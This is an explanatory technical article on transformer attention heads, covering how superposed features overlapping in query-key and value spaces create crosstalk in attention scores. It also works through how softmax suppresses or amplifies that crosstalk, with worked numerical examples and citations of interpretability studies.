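# Interference between superposed features in transformer attention

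## Attention heads, features and superposition

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which are ordinary neural-network layers that process each position separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. A head works with short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, but far more properties of a text than that could affect where the head should attend and what it should copy. Interpretability researchers therefore expect many properties to share the same few dimensions. When properties share dimensions, the presence of one can disturb the reading of another, which is called interference.

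### One attention head, step by step

At every position $i$ the transformer maintains a vector $x_i$, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. A head begins by multiplying the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_i = W_K x_i,\qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The residual stream has $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, and each of these three vectors has only $d_k$, the head dimension. To settle where position $i$ attends, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and scales the result:

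$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

This number is the attention score. The square root keeps scores in a workable range, since the dot product of two vectors with $d_k$ independent random entries of mean zero and variance one has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d_k}$. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})},$$

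which are positive and sum to one. Only the differences between scores matter here: a position whose score is higher by 1 than another's receives about 2.7 times its weight. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O\, y_i.$$

The layer adds $o_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$, and does the same for every other head. (Real models also have a normalisation step before each layer and some way of encoding position, which these formulas leave out.)

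Because the attention weights sum to one, a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Trained models commonly put it on the first token, which then serves as an attention sink. And because the output is a weighted average of the values, any irrelevant content in a value passes through with the same weight as the relevant content. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, builds on both consequences.

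### Where to attend and what to move

The four matrices act in pairs, which becomes visible when one substitutes the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this rewriting to split a head into two parts that one can study separately. The first matrix, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The second, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends there. They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment on a model that has attention layers only: run it once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. On the second run the model's output is a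 linear function of the tokens.

Both matrices have $d_{\text{model}}$ rows and columns, but their rank is at most $d_k$ because each maps its input through a space of $d_k$ dimensions. With a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a head dimension of 128, at least 3,968 independent directions in the residual stream have no effect on the head's keys. The same holds for its queries and its values.

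The split between the QK and OV circuits also limits what one head can do. In small one-layer models, Elhage and Nanda's group found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but the OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. This error would occur even if no two properties shared a direction. Avoiding it takes a second head, so what a model can compute with attention depends partly on how its heads combine.

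### Features as directions

A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that a model represents as a direction in its activations. Suppose that the features have directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and are present with strengths $f_1, \dots, f_n$. The activation vector is then

$$h = f_1 u_1 + f_2 u_2 + \dots + f_n u_n,$$

and a later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $u_i$. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from strengths to vector is linear. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, supply the familiar example: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, regard such linear representations as the natural format for a neural network, since the great bulk of its computation is matrix multiplication.

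The idea that models represent features linearly remains a working hypothesis. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) adopt it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, though they call the evidence slim. They recount an example that shows the importance of choosing the right features. Researchers trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello, and at first could recover the state of the board from its activations only with non-linear classifiers. This seemed to be a counterexample, but later work found a linear representation of whether each square belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether its piece was black or white.

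### More features than dimensions

Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so superposed features must overlap. Reading one of them then gives

$$u_i \cdot h = f_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j\, (u_i \cdot u_j).$$

The first term is the feature that the layer is after. The sum is interference.

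How tight is the space in an actual attention head? Pythia 6.9B, an open language model whose dimensions Gurnee and colleagues list, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads in each layer, each with a head dimension of 128. A query or key thus has one thirty-second of the width of the vector it comes from. Across the seven Pythia models in their study the ratio runs from 8 to 32. Two randomly chosen directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 in this model's residual stream but about 1/11 inside a head. (All 32 heads together do have 4,096 query dimensions, so the squeeze falls on each head and not on the layer as a whole.)

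The residual stream also represents many features in relatively few dimensions. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2023), Neel Nanda gives the example of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, where superposition is almost unavoidable. Features can therefore overlap before a head reads them, and the head's projection can increase the overlap. But a head can also discard features it doesn't use, so overlap in the residual stream doesn't establish how much superposition a given head contains.

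Overlapping features cause little interference when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. An absent feature has strength zero, so it adds nothing to the sum above. Elhage, Hume and their colleagues demonstrated this in a small artificial network that compresses a list of feature strengths $f$ into a shorter vector $h = Wf$, where the columns of $W$ are the directions $u_i$. The network then approximates the original list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a learned offset. One experiment used 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were dense, but as the researchers made them sparser, it stored additional features by letting directions overlap, starting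 with those of the less important features.

The training loss explains the difference. When exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, *Toy Models of Superposition* gives it as

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert u_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(u_i \cdot u_j + b_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the cost of interference. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it at no cost. A slightly negative offset $b_j$ removes small positive overlaps as well. A purely linear network has no such filter, and for it storing more features than dimensions never pays.

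This toy model's designers called it very unclear what generalises from it to trained language models. Gurnee and colleagues offer some direct evidence from Pythia 1B, where they found three neurons in one layer that all respond to the phrase "social security", though each also responds to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three neurons' activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. Because these neurons are in an MLP layer, the case supports superposition in language models generally but does not test it in attention.

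### Two kinds of interference

Overlapping features can cause two different errors, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating and simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the other absent, and the model has to tell which is present. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to register both without mistaking the combination for a single, unusually strong feature.

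Suppose two features A and B are each on with probability $p$, independently of each other, and otherwise off. Their directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3.

| Features present | Reading along A's direction | Correct answer for A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | absent | $(1-p)^2$ |
| B only | 0.3 | absent | $p(1-p)$ |
| A only | 1 | present | $p(1-p)$ |
| A and B | 1.3 | present, at normal strength | $p^2$ |

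Any cut-off between 0.3 and 1 handles the alternating case. The simultaneous case is harder because the network must treat 1 and 1.3 as the same but 0.3 as different. Gurnee and colleagues consider the alternating case fairly straightforward, and the simultaneous case much harder, for both softmax and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use in their MLP layers. Their argument assumes that features are either on or off. If features vary in strength, even the alternating case gets harder, since a weak A can give the same reading as a strong B.

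The two errors also occur at different rates. Exactly one of the two features is present with probability $2p(1-p)$, roughly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small, whereas both are present with probability $p^2$. Nanda's glossary gives the example of two features that each occur 1% of the time and point in opposite directions. The dimension they share is useful on about 2% of inputs and fails badly on 0.01%.

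The benefit of representing a feature and the harm from alternating interference are both proportional to the feature's frequency $p$, so their ratio stays about the same as the feature gets rarer. Only the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks relative to the benefit. Because toy models use more superposition as features get rarer, Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference is what limits superposition. The extreme case is a set of features that exclude one another. The phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token, so their features never interfere simultaneously at that position. Toy models tend to give features that often occur together directions with little overlap.

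### Recovering the features, and where attention is exposed

Recovering superposed features from an activation vector is ambiguous because there are more feature directions than dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) resolves this ambiguity by favouring combinations of few directions. This small network converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction for each non-zero entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active entries. Researchers then examine which texts activate each direction to see whether it corresponds to a recognisable feature.

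SAEs are not always necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. But queries, keys and values have no equivalent neurons. One can rotate a head's queries and keys together without changing any dot product between them, so their individual coordinates have no special status and don't provide a ready-made list of candidate features.

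Interference can affect attention in three places. First, overlap among queries and keys adds an unwanted term, or crosstalk, to the attention scores, which can change where a head attends. Second, overlap among values mixes unrelated content into the head's output, even when the head attends to the right position. Gurnee and colleagues expected superposition in queries, keys and values on general grounds, as a way of storing features that the model has already computed. Third, interference can arise among heads if a layer carries out more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour over several of them. Gurnee and colleagues consider this kind of superposition, which occurs in the computation itself, more complex and less well understood, and could cite only preliminary findings for it.

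## How overlapping features produce spurious attention scores

An attention score depends on every feature present at the two positions, because the query and the key are linear functions of the whole residual stream. The formula $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. One can therefore split the score into contributions from pairs of features, and separate the match that the head has learned to detect from everything else.

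### The score as a sum over feature pairs

Let the residual stream at the query position contain features with strengths $f_p$, and at the key position the same features with strengths $g_r$:

$$x_i = \sum_p f_p u_p, \qquad x_j = \sum_r g_r u_r.$$

Substituting both sums into the formula gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_p \sum_r f_p\, g_r\, G_{pr}, \qquad G_{pr} = \frac{u_p^\top W_{QK}\, u_r}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

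The number $G_{pr}$ is the score that results when the query position holds only feature $p$ and the key position only feature $r$, both at strength 1. Suppose the head has learned to attend from positions with feature 1 to earlier positions with feature 1. (The pair could just as well consist of two different features, such as "pronoun" in the query and "name" in the key.) Then

$$s_{ij} = f_1 g_1 G_{11} + \sum_{(p,r) \neq (1,1)} f_p\, g_r\, G_{pr}.$$

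The first term is the intended match, and the sum contains the crosstalk. Some terms in the sum may also be intended matches, since a head may use several feature pairs. The formula gives the size of each term but not whether it serves the head's function, so separating learned connections from interference weights takes further evidence.

With $a$ active features on the query side and $b$ on the key side, the score has $ab$ terms, of which $ab - 1$ are not the intended one. If those other terms are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their variances add up, and their sum has a standard deviation of

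$$\sigma\sqrt{ab-1} \approx \sigma\sqrt{ab}.$$

For a rough estimate of the interference, suppose all features have strength 1 and point in random directions within the head, and the intended pair contributes exactly 1. Any other pair then contributes about $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, positive or negative.

| Active features on each side | Other pairs | Noise at $d_k = 64$ | Noise at $d_k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
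| 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 99 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 399 | 2.50 | 1.77 |

With ten active features on each side, the noise is about as large as the match. A long context makes the true match harder to pick out, because it has to outscore the highest-scoring distractor and not just a typical one. Among 1,000 distractors, the highest score is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean. Even with five active features on each side and 128 dimensions, that score is about 1.4, which is more than the true match would score without interference.

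Heads can do much better than random directions. The query and key matrices can shrink features the head doesn't need, which lowers the effective values of $a$ and $b$. A head can also rely on several matching features. If the query and key share $m$ intended pairs, those add up to $m$, while the noise from the remaining pairs is only about $m/\sqrt{d_k}$. When $d_k$ is 128, the intended signal is therefore roughly 11 times the noise.

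Unwanted terms can add up to more than the square-root law predicts, because the law assumes they are negative as often as positive. If 99 unwanted terms average 0.02 instead of zero, they add about 2 to the score, which is more than the random noise the table gives for 99 pairs at either head dimension. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) models interference as a tiny random perturbation of queries and keys. This is a convenient approximation for many small, unrelated overlaps, but it leaves out the systematic error that arises when the same few features keep appearing together.

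### Overlap in the residual stream and overlap from projection

Some features already overlap in the residual stream. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 residual stream dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. If a head compares queries and keys along overlapping directions without correcting for the overlap, the overlap appears directly in $G_{pr}$.

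An attention head can correct some of this interference. Take two features with directions $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose dot product is 0.6. Reading along $u_1$ picks up both features, but reading along $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. However, the new reading vector has length 1.25 instead of 1, so it picks up more from features in unrelated directions. The head can also cancel only a limited set of features this way, because a nonzero vector in 4,096 dimensions cannot be orthogonal to 128,000 directions in general position.

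The projection to $d_k$ dimensions can create overlap even where the residual stream has none. Imagine $n$ perfectly orthogonal features and a head that should match each feature to itself and to nothing else. The matrix $G$ would then have to be the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $G$ passes through the head's query-key space, so its rank is at most $d_k$. When $n$ exceeds $d_k$, some entries off the diagonal must differ from zero. If every diagonal entry is 1, the average square of the others is at least

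$$\frac{n - d_k}{d_k\,(n-1)}.$$

This follows from a standard inequality: the square of the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is at most its rank times the sum of all its squared entries. For 1,000 features and 128 dimensions, the typical off-diagonal entry must be at least 0.083, and random directions give 0.088, so training can hardly reduce the average overlap in such a head. It can, however, put the large entries on pairs of features that rarely occur together.

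In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observed what happens in a small trained model when an attention head has too few dimensions for its features. Each of 16 positions carried two hidden variables and one of ten labels. A separate "selector" vector carried the same hidden variables as one of the positions, and a single attention head had to find that position and output its label. The input vectors had 32 dimensions, enough for all the coordinates of the hidden variables, but the head had only 8 or 16. When the coordinates fitted into the head, $G$ was close to diagonal, so each coordinate in the query interacted mainly with the same coordinate in the key. When they did not fit, strong entries appeared off the diagonal. In one version of the task these entries were not symmetric, so feature $p$ in the query could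 interact with feature $r$ in the key differently from how $r$ in the query interacted with $p$ in the key.

The head could still perform well despite these extra interactions. Accuracy was 99% in every setting except the version with continuous hidden variables and 8 head dimensions, where it fell to around 85%.

With enough dimensions, training may remove overlap between features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) analyses a toy head with two query features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two key features, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The pair $(x_1, y_1)$ already lies along the head's strongest directions. If the head's weights are fixed but $x_2$ and $y_2$ can change, these two become orthogonal to $x_1$ and $y_1$. But the analysis includes an explicit penalty on interference, so part of the pressure towards orthogonality is assumed rather than a result of attention itself. The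 result also doesn't carry over to a head with more features than dimensions, because those features can't all be orthogonal.

### Five features in two dimensions

When each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, the compression network in *Toy Models of Superposition* stores five features in two dimensions as the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose an attention head arranges five features this way in a two-dimensional query-key space, with the same directions for queries and keys. The cosine is then 0.309 between neighbouring features and −0.809 between the others. The average squared overlap is 0.375, the minimum possible for five features in two dimensions under the bound above.

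Suppose the query contains feature 1 at strength 1, and the scores are scaled so that a perfect match gives 1. Features 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1 on the pentagon.

| Key | Features in the key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at strength 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 and 5, each at strength 1 | 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618 |
| B, doubled | 2 and 5, each at strength 2 | 1.236 |
| C | 1 and 3, each at strength 1 | 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 |
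| D | 1, 3 and 4, each at strength 1 | 1 − 0.809 − 0.809 = −0.618 |

Key B doesn't contain feature 1, but at double strength it scores higher than the true match. Features 2 and 5 lie symmetrically on either side of feature 1, so their sum points in the same direction as feature 1. At strength 2 each, they produce the same key vector as feature 1 at strength 1.236, so no change to the query could separate the two cases.

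The same problem can occur in the query. If the query contains features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, their sum points in the direction of feature 2. A key containing only feature 2 then scores 0.618, while a key containing features 1 and 3 scores only 0.382. The lower score is the sum of two matches of 1 each and two cross terms of −0.809 each.

Sparsity limits how often such combinations occur. If each of the five features is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present together at about 8% of positions. Most keys therefore contain at most one feature, and when all strengths are equal, a key with a single feature never scores higher than the true match. However, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference* notes that an adversary can craft an input that activates features in combinations that natural data never produces. Keys B and D contain combinations of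 this kind.

### Hidden matches, strong features and useful similarity

Keys C and D contain the feature that the head should find but still score poorly. In an attention score, negative overlap can cancel a true match, just as positive overlap can imitate one, because nothing removes the negative terms before they enter the sum. A ReLU does remove negative overlap, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes positive overlap as the harmful kind. Features that point in opposite directions may therefore cause little interference in a ReLU layer but a lot in an attention head, if a query for one feature often meets a key that contains both.

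A negative term in an attention score can also be learned. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Head 0 in layer 10 helps copy the name "Mary" to the end. In this head, they found that the "Mary" feature in the query has a clear negative interaction with the same feature in the key, which lowers attention to the correct name. The query gets its "Mary" feature from two heads in layer 9 that have already written that name. The researchers concluded that the layer 10 head inhibits both names and tells them apart by their order in the sentence. Because the effect is consistent and its source can be traced, it looks more like a learned rule than accidental overlap between features, though this doesn't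 prove that the rule helps.

A weakly related feature can also produce a false match if it is strong enough, because the score multiplies the strengths by the overlap. In the pentagon, feature 2 alone has to reach a strength of about 3.2 to score as high as feature 1 at strength 1. The normalisation before each layer limits the total length of the residual vector but not one feature's share of it. False matches of this kind can arise without superposition. In the continuous version of the task that Lee and colleagues used, a distractor with large values in roughly the right direction can outscore the correct position, so their drop to 85% accuracy does not measure crosstalk alone.

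Correlated features make errors systematic. If features 2 and 5 of the pentagon usually occur together, key B is no longer rare, and a head that detects feature 1 will keep attending to it. Gurnee and colleagues noted that toy models tend not to learn such arrangements. But attention compares features at different positions, so features that never interfere within one position can still interfere in attention. The phrases "social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same token, but they can easily occur in the same document. A query containing one of them may then be compared with a key containing the other, and their overlap contributes to the score.

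Correlation also makes it harder to say which feature caused a score. When Lee and colleagues divided attention scores between two features whose subspaces might overlap, the shared part went to whichever feature they subtracted first.

Some apparent crosstalk is useful. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When the model is about to predict a token that has already occurred in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's probability. In one example, the text reads "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully", and the model favours "wrapping", but the correct continuation is "sealing". The head attends to "Wrap" and suppresses "wrapping", which improves the prediction. This looks like crosstalk in $G$ because a query for one token has matched the key of another.

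In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the token the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most, but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a relative of the attended token, such as a plural, another verb form or the same word with a capital letter. The directions of these related tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, which they consider only part of the explanation. If related tokens such as "Wrap" and "wrapping" had orthogonal directions, the head would have to learn each connection between them separately.

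The same head has a broader preference for capitalised words. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only the match between predicted and earlier tokens, they recovered just 25% of its effect on the model's output. In the real model, the head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as in this reconstruction. Adding related tokens and a learned adjustment for each vocabulary item raised the recovered share to 61%, but 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures (out of 6,000 cases) involved a capitalised word. In $G$, such a preference appears as a column of positive entries for many query features, with no specific match to justify them. However, names may be worth attending to whatever the query contains, and McDougall and colleagues suspect that their reconstruction misses cases where suppressing a word is correct. A large off-diagonal entry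 therefore shouldn't be counted as an error without evidence that it harms the model's performance.

### Evidence from trained models

There is little direct evidence that superposition causes wrong attention in trained language models. Plenty of evidence shows that models attend to irrelevant text, but it doesn't establish why. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared right and wrong answers by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. The model attended much more to the added text when it answered wrongly. This is a correlation, and the model may attend to the wrong sentences because it has already misunderstood the problem. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend to an irrelevant opening such as "Computers are useful." and at the same time contribute less to the correct answer. Feature overlap could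 explain why these heads attend there, but so could a learned tendency to attend to the subject of any nearby sentence.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studied a much simpler task, in which a model has to recall the most recently written bit and ignore everything since. Trained transformers still made sporadic errors. The paper attributes such failures to insufficient coverage of the training data, a cause unrelated to a lack of dimensions.

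McDougall and colleagues tested the copy-suppression head with one token direction in the query and one in the key, for every pair in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For 95.7% of the tokens, the identical token gave the highest score, even though the head has only 64 dimensions. For the other 4.3%, roughly two thousand tokens, a different token scored higher, although related forms like "Wrap" and "wrapping" may account for some of these. Because the test has one feature on each side, it measures single entries of $G$ and not the accumulated noise from many active features.

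The same head was harder to explain on real text. Its attention averaged 0.21, and keeping only the part of the key that encodes the attended token lowered it by a median of 0.09. Parts of the query unrelated to the predicted token also mattered, and the researchers could not say what these parts represent. They could be crosstalk, but a second, unidentified feature that accompanies the intended match fits the results better, because the unexplained part of the query tended to matter most where the match also mattered most. Random interference would not be expected to follow that pattern.

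Makelov and colleagues' sentence-completion study gives the clearest view of a whole double sum. They approximated each query and key as an average plus three features: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and the order of the two. This gives nine feature pairs, plus the terms involving the averages. In head 0 of layer 10, most pairs clustered tightly around zero, and only the three that matched a feature with itself were sizeable. Crosstalk between the known features was therefore small for this head. However, the prompts came from a few templates, so most of the features that vary in ordinary text stayed fixed or disappeared into the averages. Noise that grows with the number of active features would hardly show up here.

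The best candidate for actual crosstalk comes from Lee and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Their prompts placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. Some heads find the box partly by its order in the list and partly by the identity of the object. In one example, the order part of the score also gave weight to Box B, and the identity part to Box A, though neither was the correct box. The subspace for order usually had only two or three dimensions, so the directions for the nine places in the list cannot all be orthogonal. However, order may be a single feature with several dimensions, in which the overlap between neighbouring places reflects their closeness in the list. Order and identity also left part of the score unexplained. Lee and colleagues leave open how often superposition occurs in the query-key spaces of real models.

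## How softmax suppresses weak crosstalk, and when it fails

Crosstalk in the scores affects a head's output only through the attention weights. Softmax suppresses weak crosstalk relative to a clear match but amplifies strong crosstalk, because a position that scores $\Delta$ higher than another gets $e^{\Delta}$ times the weight. A crosstalk term of 0.3 makes a distractor's weight 1.35 times as large, which hardly matters when the true match scores 8 higher and gets about 3,000 times the weight. But a crosstalk term of 5 makes the distractor's weight almost 150 times as large.

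### Softmax compared with a threshold

A ReLU with a slightly negative offset sets small overlaps to exactly zero, however many there are. Softmax gives every position a positive weight, so a thousand distractors with tiny weights can together take a large share of the attention.

Softmax also removes crosstalk that is equal at every position, because the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. For example, if 99 small unwanted terms come from features present at every position and together add 2 to every score, the weights stay the same.

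The drawback is that softmax weights depend only on how scores compare within the same context. A position that scores 3 gets nearly all the weight if a hundred other positions score −5, but almost none if they score 8. A head therefore cannot use its weights to indicate that even the best match is poor, which is one reason attention sinks form.

How large a lead does the match need? If it scores higher than each of $n$ distractors by the same gap $\Delta$, its weight is

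$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The match's weight exceeds one half when $\Delta > \log n$ (natural log). The required gap is 4.6 for 100 distractors, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000, so a context ten times as long needs an extra 2.3. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 takes another 2.2 at any length. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) uses the same formula as a lower bound on the match's weight when every distractor scores at least $\Delta$ below the match.

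### A worked example

Adler's constructions give each item a random signature, a vector of $d_k$ entries that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For example, a head with 64 dimensions might use the signature of the item at each position as the key, and the signature of the item to find as the query. The matching key's dot product with the query is 64, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives it a score of 8. Two different signatures agree in about half their entries, so the scores of keys that don't match have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

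A distractor with a score of exactly 0 adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator of the softmax. Distractors with random scores add more on average, because the exponential raises the high scores by more than it lowers the low ones. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ the average is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is about 1.65 when $\sigma = 1$. The match's weight is then approximately

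$$a \approx \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + n\,e^{\sigma^2/2}}.$$

Now suppose the query and every key contain two active features each, so each vector is the sum of two signatures. The matching key shares one feature with the query, and that feature still adds 8 to the key's score. Each distractor's score is now the sum of four random terms, which raises its standard deviation to 2 and its average contribution to the softmax denominator to $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

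| Distractors | Weight of the match, all distractors at 0 | One feature per position ($\sigma = 1$) | Two features per position ($\sigma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Going from one feature to two has the same effect as multiplying the number of distractors by about 4.5.

The formula treats the scores as normally distributed and replaces the distractors' total with its expected value. For 1,000 distractors, the actual total typically differs from that value by about 4% when $\sigma = 1$ and by almost a quarter when $\sigma = 2$. The formula also fixes the match's own score at 8, which is a more serious simplification. With two features on each side, three unintended pairs also contribute to that score and give it a standard deviation of about 1.7. At $n = 1{,}000$, the weight falls from 0.29 to 0.07 if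 the score is one standard deviation below 8, and rises to 0.69 if it is one standard deviation above.

With five features on each side, the distractors' standard deviation is 5. The formula no longer describes a typical case because a few very high scores dominate the expected value. The highest of 1,000 distractors scores about 16, twice the intended contribution of 8. Softmax will usually concentrate the head's attention on a wrong position, with a weight high enough to look like confident retrieval.

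More dimensions help in this example because the match's score is $\sqrt{d_k}$, while the standard deviation of the distractors' scores stays the same. With one feature per position, the match keeps more than half the weight as long as $\sqrt{d_k}$ exceeds $\log n + 0.5$. By this measure, a head with 64 dimensions can tolerate about 1,800 distractors, and one with 128 dimensions about 50,000. The head dimension must therefore grow roughly as $(\log n)^2$ with the number of distractors $n$, and Adler derives the same growth for attention with the standard scaling.

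### Attention without softmax

Linear attention omits the exponential and uses the scores directly as coefficients, which avoids the quadratic growth of memory and computation with context length but lets far more crosstalk into the output. In the worked example with one feature per position and 1,000 distractors, if every position has a value vector of length 1 in a random direction, the match contributes a vector of length 8 and each distractor contributes one of length about 1. Because the distractor vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.25.

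With the exponential, the match has a coefficient of $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, while the distractors' coefficients have a root mean square of $e \approx 2.7$. Their sum has a length of about 86, so the signal is about 35 times the noise. (Softmax also divides everything by a common denominator, which leaves this ratio unchanged.)

The ratio is 35 even though the attention weight is only 0.64, because the other 0.36 is spread over 1,000 values in unrelated directions, which mostly cancel. If all the distractors had the same value vector, their contributions would add up and the ratio would fall to 1.8. The ratio for linear attention would stay near 0.25, so softmax's advantage would shrink from a factor of 140 to a factor of 7.

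Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, give general formulas for this comparison. They treat attention as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and returns a value when given its key. Their piece, which they describe as closer to a blog post than a formal paper, assumes independent, normally distributed keys and values. If $\kappa$ is the function that turns a query and a key into a coefficient, and the query equals the stored key $k_i$, the ratio of noise power to signal power is

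$$\frac{N\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\kappa(k_j, k_i)^2\right]}{\kappa(k_i, k_i)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of stored pairs and power means squared length. For linear attention this comes to about $N/d_k$. For the exponential it is about

$$N \exp\!\left(-\frac{2(\tau - 1)}{\tau^2}\, d_k\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the number that divides the dot product, normally $\sqrt{d_k}$. With 64 dimensions and 1,000 pairs, the two formulas give 15.6 and 0.0008. Converted from power to length and inverted, these are the ratios of 0.25 and 35 above. To keep the noise constant as $N$ grows, linear attention needs dimensions in proportion to $N$, whereas attention with the exponential needs them only in proportion to $(\log N)^2$.

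Zhong and colleagues add that lowering the temperature $\tau$ improves retrieval as long as it stays above 1, but their own formula supports this only down to $\tau = 2$. By that formula, the exponential does worse than linear attention at $\tau = 1$, because extremely rare distractors that score close to the match dominate the average. A typical set of 1,000 random keys contains no such distractors. The match's unscaled dot product is 64, and the closest distractor's is about 26.

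The exponential separates keys better because it implicitly compares them in a much larger space. Its power series is

$$e^{q \cdot k} = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2} + \dots,$$

and $(q \cdot k)^2$ equals the dot product of two longer vectors that contain all $d_k^2$ products of pairs of coordinates. Higher powers correspond to larger spaces still, though Zhong and colleagues found that limited numerical precision effectively ends the series after seven or eight terms. Linear attention keeps only the term $q \cdot k$. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) also derives linear attention as an approximation of softmax attention, by rewriting the latter as a recurrent network, and notes that linear forms typically lag in accuracy.

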